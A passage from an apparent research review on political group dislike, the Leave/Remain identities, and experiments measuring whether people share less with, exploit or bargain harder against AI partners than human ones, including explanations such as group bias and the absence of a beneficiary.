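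Both camps have evidence that disagreement itself causes some dislike. They disagree about whether a party label adds much once people know what someone believes. The answer would matter for AI systems with political standing. If policy is the main cause, people's feelings about AI voters would depend largely on what those voters wanted, and AI systems with a wide range of opinions might attract little dislike as a group. If identity is the main cause, people might distrust even an AI system that agreed with them about taxes and housing.

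### Leavers and Remainers

On 23 June 2016, 52% of voters in a British referendum chose to leave the European Union. Not long before, few people had cared much about the question. In 2015, fewer than 10% named the EU among the two most important issues facing the country. In a 2005 survey, only 15% accepted the label "Eurosceptic" when offered it, and only a fifth of those felt they had a lot more in common with other Eurosceptics. The names "Leave" and "Remain" were also new. They came from the Electoral Commission, which in 2015 replaced the proposed answers "Yes" and "No" with wording voters would find clearer.

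In *Divided by the Vote*, Hobolt, Leeper and Tilley (2020) studied how "Leaver" and "Remainer" became identities. They treat Leavers and Remainers as opinion-based groups, whose members define themselves by a shared view. Holding the view isn't enough, because a person can want to leave the EU without thinking of other Leavers as "us".

Most people came to identify with one side of the Brexit debate. In September 2017, 75% of respondents called themselves Leavers or Remainers, while 74% identified with a political party. The researchers measured emotional attachment with questions such as whether people said "we" when they spoke about their side and whether criticism of it felt like a personal insult. On a scale from 1 to 5, Leavers and Remainers both averaged 3.4 in one survey, compared with 2.9 for Conservatives and 3.0 for Labour supporters. In another survey, the Brexit and party scores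 were closer. Both identities were also stable, with 87% of people keeping the same Brexit identity and 81% keeping the same party identity between July 2016 and June 2017.

Remainers and Leavers each held a low opinion of the other side and a higher one of their own. On a five-point scale, Remainers rated their own side an average of 3.9 for being intelligent, honest and open-minded, and rated Leavers 2.4. For being selfish, hypocritical and closed-minded, they rated their own side 1.9 and Leavers 3.6. In one of the surveys, 45% of Leavers and 30% of Remainers said they would be happy for their child to marry someone from the other side. The figures were lower for marriage across party lines, at 24% of Conservatives and 19% of Labour supporters. The other respondents may include people who didn't mind either way, so these figures can't be compared directly with the American ones for parents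 who would be upset.

Leavers and Remainers also disagreed about the economy. In January 2018, respondents rated how the economy had changed over the previous year on a scale from 1 to 5. Leavers' ratings were 0.73 points more positive than Remainers', even after the researchers controlled for party identity. The gap between Conservatives and Labour supporters was 0.58. Hobolt and colleagues interpret this as bias, because both sides were describing the same economy. But people who expected Brexit to do little economic harm may have been more likely to become Leavers, which could explain some of the gap.

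The researchers then tested whether these identities affected choices outside politics. About 1,650 people chose between fictional candidates to run the BBC, and a similar number chose between possible lodgers for their own home. Each person made five choices between two candidates, whose age, sex, background, party and Brexit position varied at random. If a characteristic made no difference, candidates with it would be chosen about half the time. Labour-supporting Remainers chose a fellow Remainer to run the BBC nearly 60% of the time, and a Leaver less than 40% of the time. People also preferred lodgers who shared their Brexit position, and this mattered more than the lodger's party.

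These experiments can't settle whether the dislike comes from identity or from disagreement over policy, because a Brexit identity is defined by an opinion. A Remainer who turns away a Leaver may dislike Leavers as a group, or may just not want to argue about Europe at home. The British case does show that strong political dislike can develop without an old party rivalry or an issue that voters have cared about for years.

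The Brexit divide also complicates the idea that hostility is weaker when divisions cut across one another. Only 35% of Leavers identified as Conservatives, and only 36% of Remainers as Labour supporters, so many people disagreed about Brexit with others in their own party. Hobolt and colleagues suspect that this made the new identities stronger, because the parties couldn't absorb the dispute into their usual competition. But Brexit did follow other existing divisions. Leavers tended to be older and to have fewer educational qualifications, so many people's neighbours and former classmates were probably on their own side.

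Britain's Leave and Remain camps have outlasted the Brexit referendum. Hobolt (2026), in *Ten years on from the referendum, Britain is still divided by Brexit*, reports that almost two-thirds of voters still identify as Leavers or Remainers. RealClearWorld's *A Decade On From Brexit, and We’re Still Divided* (2026) puts the figure at about 60% and reports that emotional attachments to these camps are much stronger than those to any party. Most referendums don't produce lasting camps, and Hobolt and colleagues doubt that every heated issue could.

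Brexit is the closest human precedent for a new political identity based on attitudes to AI. A referendum on whether AI systems should vote would make people take sides and give each side a name, even if most had thought little about the question before. Brexit is a weaker precedent for a division between humans and AI systems, because nobody could switch between those sides by changing their mind.

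### Dislike and democratic norms

Dislike would be more dangerous if it made people willing to deny their opponents fair elections or equal rights. If a party's supporters think its rivals are wicked, they may find it harder to accept losing to them and easier to forgive their own leaders for breaking the rules to stay in power.

If a survey finds that people who dislike the other party also care less about democratic norms, it can't show that one causes the other. In 2023, Broockman, Kalla and Westwood therefore examined whether changing people's dislike of the other party would also change their support for those norms. In their review of this research, Campos and Federico say that neither this study nor one by Voelkel and colleagues from the same year provides clear evidence that affective polarization leads people to abandon democratic norms. They note that Kingzette and colleagues had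 reached a different conclusion in 2021.

One reply is that the usual measure is at fault. If thermometers mainly capture feelings about politicians, those feelings may change without affecting more dangerous attitudes. Campos and Federico found that people who scored higher on their nine-statement scale were more supportive of political violence and of undemocratic actions by politicians. The three attitudes were also related to these outcomes in different ways, so an average score could hide the one that matters. But these are correlations, and the scale alone isn't enough to establish which came first. People who already approve of political violence may describe their politics in moral terms because of it.

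A temporary change in feeling may also have less effect than dislike built up over twenty years of elections. The result may differ between countries, too. The United States was the exception in the nine-country experiment that the University of Bergen described, so researchers who study only Americans could miss an effect that exists elsewhere.

The American experiments give some reason to think that people can loathe their opponents and still accept their right to vote and govern. That right was well established long before the present hostility. An AI system that had only just gained political standing would have no such history, so people might refuse it rights out of a dislike too weak to make them take established rights away from human opponents.

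## How much worse do people treat AI systems than people?

People treat machines worse than they treat other people mainly when being generous means giving something up. In experiments, they share less with a machine and more readily exploit its cooperation, although they expect it to cooperate about as often as a person would. The difference in treatment is moderate on average, and an experiment in Japan found no clear evidence of one.

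### The average penalty

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) combined 468 results from 146 studies published between 2003 and 2024. Each study compared people's responses to a human partner with their responses to a machine that played the same role equally well. In one study, participants gave an impromptu speech and then heard feedback from either a robot or a person. Both followed the same script, and the person had practised speaking at the robot's pace. Without this matching, people might treat a machine badly just because it performed badly.

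The results are in Hedges' *g*, which is the effect size *d* corrected for small samples. A negative figure means machines got less of whatever was measured than humans did. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Response | *g* | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour, such as sharing money | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
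| Moral engagement, such as feeling guilty | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |
| Liking the partner | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 | 28 |
| Strategic play in economic games | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 | 13 |
| Behavioural trust, such as taking a risk on the partner | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |

The penalty for prosocial behaviour is the largest in the table. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person dealing with a machine would be less generous than a randomly chosen person dealing with a human about 68% of the time, rather than the 50% expected with no penalty. The penalty is about twice the average of 0.32 that Balliet, Wu and De Dreu found for favouritism between human groups, although the two meta-analyses cover different mixtures of tasks. The estimate of the penalty is based on only nine studies, but their results were fairly consistent.

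The confidence intervals for trust and strategic play include zero, so people may treat AI systems no worse than humans in these areas. People seem as willing to rely on a machine as on a person when doing so could benefit them.

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), the preprint by Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, gives the same estimates and breaks some of them down. People liked machines less than humans when the two looked different (*g* = −0.54), but there was no clear difference when their appearance matched (−0.06). In six studies where participants faced an opponent, they were more satisfied with the interaction when the opponent was a machine (0.49). That is hard to reconcile with the idea that people especially hate machine rivals. However, Zhou and colleagues note that researchers have paid little attention to hostility, blame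 and distrust, so the meta-analysis is better evidence of a lack of generosity towards machines than of the presence or absence of ill will.

None of the studies used generative AI. Most of the machines were simple by today's standards, and in some studies a hidden person controlled them. The average is therefore a baseline from before people became used to talking with large language models.

### Bargaining in groups of three

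Most of this research paired one person with one partner. In politics, people also choose whom to make deals with, and a majority can leave someone out. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) studied this in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, in which 2,234 people in the United States played online in groups of three.

Each group had to divide 12 points. Any two players could decide the division by choosing the same one and holding it for ten seconds. The third player could join them, but the other two could also agree to give that player nothing. A point was worth 25.5 pence at the start of a round and lost value steadily until it was worth nothing after two minutes. The same three people played ten rounds together, and the researchers paid each of them for one round picked at random.

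The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but every player was a person. Players saw themselves marked only as "You", so they did not know their own label. Those labelled "AI" therefore had no reason to start out bargaining differently. If they earned less, the cause had to be how others responded to the label.

In groups with both labels, players labeled human earned an average of 87.9 pence per round, and players labeled AI earned 72.5 pence, about 18% less (*d* = 0.44). The gap began with the opening offers. When players labeled human faced one opponent of each kind, they offered 3.33 points to the one labeled human and 2.39 to the one labeled AI. Players labeled AI made similar offers, 3.23 and 2.58, since they too believed they were a human facing one human and one machine.

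AI-labelled players were also included in fewer final deals, 83.5% of rounds compared with 88.2% for human-labelled players. But exclusion accounted for only 29% of the earnings gap, and worse terms for the other 71%. Even when all three players accepted a deal, those with the AI label earned about 12 pence less. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of bargaining, Baranski, Geraldes and colleagues found that women earned less than men mostly because others left them out. Godazgar and colleagues point out that a safeguard that only tracks who takes part in decisions can miss an unequal division of the gains.

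The penalty was nearly twice as large when humans appeared to be in the majority. It was 22.3 pence per round in groups with two human labels and one AI label, and 11.7 pence in groups with two AI labels and one human label. One possible reason is that a preference for humans can be mutual only when two players are labelled human. Each then sees the other as the only human opponent, so both have the same reason to make a deal, whereas a player with the only human label has no human opponent to prefer.

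The two-player deals fit this explanation. Among players who faced one opponent of each kind, those with the human label made 62.9% of their two-player deals with the human. Those with the AI label made 52.8% of theirs with the human, which was not clearly different from an even split. If AI systems were a small minority in a body that decided by majority, they might do badly for the same reason, even if no human deliberately organized against them.

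Godazgar and colleagues also predicted that players would exploit AIs, keeping more for themselves in two-player deals with an AI than with a human. Players facing one opponent of each kind kept 5.37 points with an AI partner and 5.26 with a human one, a difference too small to rule out chance in the two-sided tests they reported. The difference in points would have been significant in the more lenient one-sided test they had originally planned, but the difference in money would not. The experiment therefore neither supports nor refutes the exploitation hypothesis.

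The researchers told some groups that their opponents might include AI agents acting independently. They told others that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI agent, which implied that a person would gain or lose from the outcome. The researchers expected people to treat these delegates better, but the gap was 14.8 pence for delegates and 16.0 pence for independent agents. The estimates are uncertain enough that a modest difference is possible. Still, people who let an AI bargain for them may end up with less money. The players seemed fairly open to doing so, averaging 4.1 on a six-point scale of willingness to delegate future negotiations to AI.

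Younger players showed more of the bias than older ones. In opening offers, players under 30 gave a human opponent 0.86 points more than an AI, while those aged 50 or over gave 0.47 points more. This finding is exploratory, but it gives little support to the idea that the bias will disappear as generations that grew up with AI replace older ones.

### Disclosure

Earlier experiments tested whether people would warm to machines that proved to be good partners. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency-efficiency tradeoff in human-machine cooperation*, Bonnefon, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a person or a bot. As Yasseri and colleagues explain, the researchers told some participants the truth about their partner and misled others into believing that a bot was human or that a human was a bot. This separated the effect of how a partner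 played from the effect of what participants believed it to be.

The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when participants knew they were bots. Participants' initial bias persisted even though the bots kept showing that they were willing to cooperate. Bias also seemed to persist in the bargaining experiment, where the earnings gap showed no clear change over ten rounds with the same partners.

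The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human-Machine Interactions* suggests that a help desk run by bots might assist callers more efficiently if the bots could pass as people. AI systems would have less chance to benefit from passing as people if the law gave them votes or rights of their own, because somebody would have to establish which participants were AI systems, and that information would probably become public.

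### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

People might cooperate less with a partner they know is a machine because they expect it to behave selfishly, or because they expect it to cooperate and choose to exploit it. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) compared these explanations in nine experiments, mostly with games that people played only once.

In one trust game, the first player can end the game, which leaves both players with 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can then give both of them 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Among second players who were given the decision, 75% chose 70 points each when the first player was human, but only 34% did when the first player was an AI.

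Mistrust can't explain this difference, because the second players already knew that their partner had cooperated. They hadn't expected worse of the AI beforehand either, as about 83% had predicted that an AI would cooperate and 79% that a human would. People who played first, and had to trust their partner, cooperated with AI systems about as often as with humans (78% and 74%). This matches the meta-analysis, in which people were less generous to machines but not clearly less trusting.

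The pattern was similar, though weaker, when both players chose at the same time. In the prisoner's dilemma, 49% cooperated with a human and 36% with an AI. In chicken, where both players get nothing if neither gives way, the figures were 69% and 56%.

Karpus and colleagues then designed a game in which a partner's cooperation was plainly a favour. The partner risked a safe gain without any chance of earning more, and the participant could split the proceeds or keep everything. When the partner was human, 43% of participants returned the favour, but when it was an AI, only 22% did. Participants who kept everything felt less guilty when the partner was an AI.

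In these games, people earned more money by exploiting a machine, so greed is enough to explain what they did. The stag hunt is a better test of hostility. Each player gets 100 points if both cooperate, a player who defects gets 50 whatever the other does, and a player who cooperates alone gets nothing. A participant who expects the partner to cooperate must therefore give up 50 points to hurt it, a sacrifice similar to one that members of a hostile bloc would make.

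Among participants who expected their partner to cooperate, only 2 out of 82 defected against a human and 7 out of 79 against an AI. The researchers attribute this small difference to participants' lower confidence in their predictions about the AI, since defecting was also the safe choice. At least 91% of those who expected the AI to cooperate chose not to beat it at their own expense. People often exploited AI for profit in these experiments, but there was little sign that they would accept a lower payoff to make it lose.

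How an AI is described may also affect people's choices. In four further experiments with 636 people, half of the participants were told that the AI earned money for an institution, and the others were told nothing about how it reasoned. Both groups still readily exploited the AI in the trust game, but in chicken they cooperated more than in the earlier experiments. The researchers put this down partly to weaker exploitation and partly to people being more cautious and cooperative in general during the COVID-19 pandemic.

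### Japan and the United States

Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan, using translated instructions and similar payments. They compared the results with those of 604 Americans from the earlier experiments. The table gives the share of participants who cooperated:

| Game and role | US, with human | US, with AI | Japan, with human | Japan, with AI |
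|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

American and Japanese participants differed most clearly as second players in the trust game. Americans were less than half as likely to share with an AI as with a human, while the gap among Japanese participants was only ten percentage points and could have been due to chance. In the prisoner's dilemma, Japanese participants treated AI and human partners almost identically.

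American and Japanese participants also differed in how guilty they felt. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who exploited a cooperative partner rated their guilt at 1.5 on average if the partner was human and 0.7 if it was an AI. Japanese participants who exploited an AI averaged 2.5 and felt about as guilty as those who exploited a human. People who feel guilty about exploiting a machine may be less inclined to do it, but the researchers measured guilt after the game, so they could not show that it influenced anyone's choice.

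There may still be a penalty in Japan. Across the relevant choices in both games combined, 61% of Japanese participants cooperated with an AI and 69% with a human. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it was real. There is stronger evidence that the penalty is smaller in Japan than in the United States, but most of it comes from the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the difference between the two countries was not statistically significant.

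Two countries are too few to show what causes the difference between them, but they give reason to doubt that an American average applies everywhere. Of the 146 studies in the meta-analysis by Zhou and colleagues, 50 took place in the United States and only 12 in Japan. Nearly all the others with a known location took place in other Western countries or elsewhere in East Asia.

### Stakes, samples and interests

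The sums of money in these experiments were small. A player in the bargaining experiment could win at most £3.06, and the AI label reduced the average bonus by about 15 pence. The largest prize in the games Karpus and colleagues ran with Americans was about two dollars. These experiments don't show whether people would be more careful to be fair when their choices have serious consequences, or less willing to be fair when fairness costs them a month's wages.

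The bargaining and exploitation experiments also recruited people who take part in online studies for money. In the bargaining experiment, about 31% of those who joined a group are missing from the final analysis, and the published figures don't show whether dropout differed by label. About 9% of those who remained said they had doubted that the AI players were really AI. If they treated these players as humans, the true penalty may be somewhat larger than the measured one.

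The design also made the labels unusually prominent. Players could not speak to one another and knew almost nothing about their opponents except whether they were human or AI. They had to identify the labels correctly to stay in the study, and afterwards reported being highly aware of them. In ordinary life, people would also know what an AI system had done, whom it worked for and what its goals were, any of which might matter more than the label.

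The most serious limitation is that no AI system in these experiments had anything to lose. In the bargaining experiment, the people behind the AI labels lost real money, but their opponents didn't know that they were people. In the two games that Karpus and colleagues compared across countries, nobody benefited from the points an AI earned. An American who took 100 points instead of sharing may have reasonably concluded that a program had no use for 70 points. That choice is weak evidence of how the same person would treat an AI system whose losses mattered, either to the system itself or legally.

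Nobody in these experiments had to decide how much to concede to an AI system with interests of its own, or faced one that could vote on the outcome. The delegates in the bargaining experiment came closest, but they bargained for someone else. Players had reason to think that a person would bear the loss, and they still offered less.

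## Do people treat AI systems worse because they see them as an outgroup?

Group bias may explain part of the machine penalty, but researchers haven't separated it from the other possible causes. In the most direct test of a rival explanation, about two-thirds of the penalty disappeared when participants knew a person would receive the machine's earnings. People can also favour a robot on their own team over a human on the other team, so being human isn't always the group membership that matters most.

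### Four explanations

Suppose Maria gives £3 out of £10 to a human stranger but only £1 to a chatbot. She could be favouring the stranger as a fellow human, which would be group bias. She could also believe that a chatbot has no mind and can't be wronged, or that nobody would ever get to spend the chatbot's pound. In a game where her partner makes choices too, she might expect a chatbot to play differently from a person. Each explanation predicts that something different would shrink the penalty:

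| Explanation | Why people give a machine less | What should shrink the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Group bias | It isn't "one of us" | Sharing some other group with the machine, such as a team |
| Doubts about its mind | It can't feel cheated | Believing that the machine can feel |
| No beneficiary | Nobody gains from the money | Knowing that a person will receive it |
| Different expectations | It may play differently from a person | Knowing what the machine has done |

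*Predicting the Machine*, a 2026 preprint, develops the last explanation, proposing that cooperation with AI fails because people struggle to predict what an artificial player will do. That difficulty can't fully explain the failure. Most of the American players in Karpus and colleagues' trust game exploited an AI that had already cooperated, and people also give machines less in the dictator game, where the recipient makes no choices to predict.

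The explanations can also overlap. In *Social Categorization and Cooperation between Humans and Computers*, De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch (2014) argued that people leave computers out of the "human" group because they think computers are less able to plan and to feel. On that view, doubts about a machine's mind produce the group bias.

### Computers as social partners

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues found that people were polite to computers and returned favours to them, even though they didn't consciously believe computers deserved this. This work led to the "computers are social actors" theory. Zhuang and colleagues explain that, under this theory, people apply social rules to machines without thinking, especially when a machine is interactive and does a human's job.

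People apply stereotypes and loyalties to machines. De Melo and colleagues describe studies in which participants thought a computer with a female voice knew more about love and relationships than one with a male voice. Participants also trusted a computer more when its on-screen face matched their own ethnicity, and favoured a computer that shared their team's rewards. These findings suggest that people sort individual machines into groups, but not that they treat all machines as a single outgroup.

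De Melo's team looked for that broader divide. In their first experiment, 47 people played a dictator game with 20 lottery tickets for a cash prize. They gave 33% of their tickets to partners they believed were people and 15% to computers. The researchers read this as a bias towards the human ingroup. But they had told participants that nobody would get the prize if a computer won the lottery, so even a participant with no feelings about computers as a group had a good reason to give them fewer tickets.

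The second experiment added ethnicity. Each of 184 participants saw a partner with a virtual face that either matched their own ethnicity or didn't. They gave 21% of their tickets to supposed humans and 15% to computers. Ethnicity made a larger difference, with 23% going to partners who shared the participant's ethnicity and 13% to those who didn't. The effect of ethnicity was similar for supposed humans and computers, although a study of this size could miss a modest difference.

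The ethnicity result is good evidence that people can show group bias towards a machine. It doesn't show that group bias caused people to treat humans and machines differently. They could have done so because they doubted that a machine has a mind, or because there was no one to enjoy the machine's prize.

In the third experiment, 116 people played in two teams of three. Each participant could keep lottery tickets, invest them for their own team or invest them for all six players. A ticket invested for the team returned 0.83 tickets to each team member, while one invested for everybody returned 0.67 to each player. The researchers measured favouritism as the percentage of tickets invested for the team minus the percentage invested for everybody:

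| Teammates | Other team | Favouritism (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Humans | 12.6 |
| Computers | Computers | 14.3 |
| Humans | Computers | 7.8 |
| Computers | Humans | 0.7 |

De Melo and colleagues concentrated on the last row, where they thought loyalty to the team and loyalty to humans had cancelled each other out. But if the two loyalties added together, favouritism should have been strongest when humans faced computers, and it was weaker there than when humans faced humans. The estimates are imprecise, so this could be chance, but the results don't fit the theory as neatly as the last row suggests.

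A fourth experiment gave 47 participants computer teammates of their own ethnicity. Participants clearly favoured their team when the human opponents were of a different ethnicity, but not when the opponents shared their ethnicity. The researchers tested whether favouritism in each group differed from zero, but not whether the two groups differed from each other. With 23 and 24 people in the groups, this is weak evidence that the opponents' ethnicity mattered.

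### Who receives the money

Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, examined the instructions from 160 earlier experiments with machine partners. In 132 of them, researchers did not tell participants what would happen to the machine's earnings. Only nine paid the earnings to a person. Much of the evidence that people treat machines worse than humans may therefore partly reflect a reluctance to give up money that no person would receive.

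They tested this with 1,198 people in the United States, of whom 899 made decisions. Participants repeatedly chose between two ways of splitting money, one of which was better for themselves. Some played a dictator game, and others responded to a partner who had let them decide. The table shows how often they chose the more generous split:

| Partner | Who receives the partner's earnings | Generous choices |
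|---|---|---|
| Human | The partner | 29.9% |
| Machine | An uninvolved participant | 24.3% |
| Machine | The machine's programmer | 23.5% |
| Machine | No information | 14.5% |
| Machine | The machine "keeps" them | 13.4% |
| Machine | Nobody | 9.4% |

Participants were 16.5 percentage points less generous to a machine that kept its earnings than to a person. The gap fell to 5.6 points when another participant received the machine's earnings. When participants were ahead, they would give up about 53 pence to raise a human partner's payoff by £1, about 31 pence to do the same for a machine whose earnings went to another participant, and roughly nothing for a machine that kept its earnings.

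Participants who received no information behaved as if the machine kept its earnings. Afterwards, 42% of them said they thought the money went to nobody, compared with only 18% of people who read the same instructions without playing. Von Schenk and colleagues suspect that players believed what made it easiest to keep the money for themselves.

This is the best evidence that the lack of a beneficiary explains much of the penalty, but it doesn't rule out group bias, because someone who favours humans as a group would also give more once a human stood to gain. The remaining 5.6 points could reflect bias against the machine as a partner. They could also come from the distance between giver and recipient, since von Schenk and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were less generous when there was an intermediary between them and the recipient.

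The researchers classed participants as "spiteful" if their choices showed a strong preference for being ahead of their partner. About 11% of participants fit this description with a human partner, compared with 41% when a machine partner kept its earnings and 55% when nobody received the machine's earnings. This isn't clear evidence of hostility, because denying money to a machine that can't spend it hurts nobody, and few participants gave up their own money to destroy a machine's earnings.

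### Bargaining on someone's behalf

The bargaining experiment by Godazgar and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the beneficiary explanation, because players labelled AI earned less even when they supposedly acted for a person. But their instructions only implied that a person would lose money from a bad deal, while von Schenk's stated who would be paid. Players also had to anticipate how their opponents would bargain, and those expectations could have lowered their offers. Godazgar and colleagues leave open whether players made low offers because of these expectations, because they gave AI lower moral standing, or both.

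In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), 78 people in Osaka divided 100 points with another person or with GPT-5.4, a large language model from OpenAI. One player made an offer, and the other could accept it or make a counteroffer, with a maximum of three offers. Each rejection made any later deal worth less to both players. In a third version, the points an AI earned could determine another participant's pay.

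Human players' opening offers averaged 41.7 points to a human and 38.2 to the AI. When the AI's points could affect a person's pay, the average offer to it was almost the same, at 38.3. However, people then accepted 98% of the AI's offers of less than half, compared with 86% without the link to pay and 85% of such offers from humans.

People accepted offers from humans and the AI at similar rates, which suggests that they aren't quicker to punish an AI for a low offer because it belongs to an outgroup. The difference in opening offers could reflect group bias, but it could also reflect doubts about the AI's mind or different expectations of how it would respond.

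The rise to 98% is hard to interpret because participants could have accepted low offers out of self-interest. To avoid hinting at the experiment's purpose, the researchers didn't tell participants that the AI's points could affect someone else. They said only that a participant's own pay might depend on an AI's earnings, so participants could have thought that some of the AI's points might come back to them. The results also depend on repeated decisions by a small group, since only 26 people took part in each version.

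### A penalty that pull scores would miss

Zhuang and colleagues expected people to discriminate more against an AI than against a human, but found almost no difference. On a scale from −12 to 12, the estimated difference in pull scores was 0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 0.61. Participants' trust in AI and attitudes towards it were unrelated to their scores.

These scores compare what a participant gives a recipient who made the same dot estimate with what they give one who made a different estimate. They don't compare what humans receive with what AI systems receive. In the AI condition, both rows of each matrix were for the AI, one for when it agreed with the participant and the other for when it disagreed, so a person who disliked AI systems could give them very little in both cases without raising the score.

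In the thirteen-column matrix from Blank's example, suppose one participant always picks column 12, which has the highest total, whichever row stands for agreement. Another always picks column 0, which has the lowest. The first gives an AI 44 points each time and the second gives it 8, but both score zero on the pull towards the largest difference because neither changes column when the rows swap.

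Zhuang's experiment is therefore good evidence that people reward agreement from an AI much as they reward it from a person, which fits the "computers are social actors" theory. It is weak evidence that people don't penalize AI systems in general. Comparing the total points given to humans and AI systems would test this better, but the article's main comparison uses only pull scores.

Other features of the design make even that comparison difficult. Participants gave away points that they couldn't keep, so they lost nothing by being generous. The researchers were deliberately vague about what an AI would do with the money. They also assigned people to the human or AI condition by the day they took part, so differences between days could have affected the results.

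Disagreeing with a statement might also make people think it came from a machine. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) asked 153 people to judge answers that humans or older language models had given to moral and everyday dilemmas. Participants agreed less with answers they believed came from AI, regardless of who wrote them. The researchers suggest that ingroup bias may play a part. But participants guessed the source themselves, and may have attributed an answer to AI because they found it cold or wrong. The researchers would need to assign the labels at random to find out whether the disagreement or the belief about the source came first.

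### One AI in a group

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, found no sign of a penalty against AI in a public goods game. Groups of three people and one bot played ten rounds. In each round, players received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared fund, which the researchers multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally among the four players. Some groups believed the bot was a person, and others knew it was an AI.

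Among 236 participants, average contributions differed by 0.4 tokens between the bot's two labels, and a statistical test ruled out a difference of 5 tokens or more in either direction. Contributions in the previous round, both participants' own and their groups', predicted contributions far better than the label did. Participants also expected similar contributions from their groups whichever label the bot had. If a machine penalty comes from expecting machines to play differently, people with similar expectations should contribute similar amounts, as they did here.

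But a biased participant had no way to penalize only the AI. Each token in the fund returned 0.375 tokens to every player, so withholding a token from the AI also withheld it from two humans. Participants saw only the group's total contribution, so they couldn't blame the AI for a poor round either. Mutzner and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their finding, and say that label effects might return if people could see what each member contributed.

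People can sometimes judge an AI partner by its behavior even when they know it is an AI. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people exchanged messages with their partners before each decision, and they cooperated with fair language-model agents about as often as with humans. They cooperated less with agents that were selfish or that cooperated almost unconditionally. If people were biased against machines as a category, the bias was weak enough for a fair partner who exchanged messages with them to overcome.

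### Robots as teammates

In *Our Robots, Our Team*, Fraune (2020) put 81 students into teams of two humans and two robots. The teams competed at guessing prices, and after each round one member of the winning team assigned a blast of noise to every player. Fraune told participants that humans and robots found the noise equally unpleasant. Some teams had humanoid robots that spoke, while others had round, wheeled robots that beeped.

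Participants gave softer blasts to teammates than to opponents, and softer blasts to humans than to robots. The team effect was much larger. Partial eta squared, which estimates the share of variation an effect explains after setting aside the other effects, was 0.59 for team membership and 0.18 for being human or robot. As a result, participants treated robot teammates better than human opponents, and this didn't clearly depend on how humanlike the robots were.

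Doubts about robots' minds can't explain why participants spared robot teammates over human opponents, because they rated the robots' capacity to feel lower, at 3.7 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.5 for the humans. Such doubts could still explain why they treated human teammates better than robot teammates. Their ratings of how much the noise hurt each kind of player didn't differ significantly, but they may have been repeating what Fraune had told them about the noise.

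Participants may have given opponents louder blasts to spare their teammates rather than out of hostility. They could assign each noise level to only one player, so sparing a teammate meant giving someone else a louder blast. They liked human opponents about as much as robot teammates, rating both 5.6 on average on a seven-point scale. Those who felt closer to their teammates gave them softer blasts, but none of the feelings Fraune compared predicted how loud the opponents' blasts were.

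*Empathy and Schadenfreude in Human–Robot Teams* found group bias in emotions during another competitive game. People felt more empathy for teammates and took more pleasure in opponents' misfortunes, and neither bias depended on whether the player was a human or a robot. However, when an opponent was to blame for the team's loss, people took extra pleasure in that player's misfortune only if the player was human. They may see a robot as an opponent without holding it responsible as they would a person.

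*Social identity in trusting artificial intelligence agents* (Sun, Xu and Xu, 2024) found a similar effect in trust games with 160 people in a Chinese laboratory and 160 Americans online. Participants trusted an AI more if it belonged to their ingroup, and also if it was humanlike. But every partner was an AI, so the experiments didn't test whether people would trust a human outsider more than an AI from their own group.

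Together, the team experiments suggest that people don't have to see machines as an outgroup. People could therefore form political alliances with AI systems that share their party or employer against humans who don't. People may also favor a robot teammate because they see it as their team's equipment. In Mutzner's experiment, participants thought of the AI more as a tool than as a teammate, even though they described it as part of the team.

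### How to isolate group bias

An experiment could isolate group bias by making human and AI partners alike in every other relevant way. Each participant would divide £10 between themselves and a partner. The researchers would pay the partner's share directly to the same charity whether the partner was a person or an AI system, so nobody could suspect that an AI would waste the money. The partner would make no decisions, so participants wouldn't need to predict its behaviour. It would also never learn what the participant gave, so a human partner would have no more chance than an AI to feel cheated.

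If participants still gave less when their partner was an AI, the researchers could vary how much the game emphasized the division between humans and machines. Half the participants would see players listed as humans and AI systems. The rest would see them listed in mixed red and blue teams, but could still tell whether each partner was a human or an AI. If group bias causes the gap in giving, the gap should be larger with the first list. It should also be larger among people who identify strongly with humanity, which the researchers would measure well before the game.

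Measuring hostility would require a separate choice, in which participants could pay to lower their partner's place in a ranking that didn't affect how much money the charity received. If they paid to lower an AI's rank more often than a human's, that would be evidence that they wanted AIs to lose.

The experiment would need about 980 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 5.6 percentage points, the size that remained in von Schenk's study. This assumes that each person makes one choice between a generous split and a selfish one. Most of the experiments in which researchers interpret the machine penalty as group bias have been far smaller.

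## Does the presence of AI strengthen identification with humanity?

Thinking about robots or AI systems can make people feel somewhat closer to humanity as a whole. The evidence that it makes them treat one another better is mixed, and several studies found that it makes them treat one another worse. A person can feel close to humanity without disliking AI systems, and the main studies of human identity didn't test whether people who feel closer to humanity also tend to dislike AI systems.

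### Widening the ingroup

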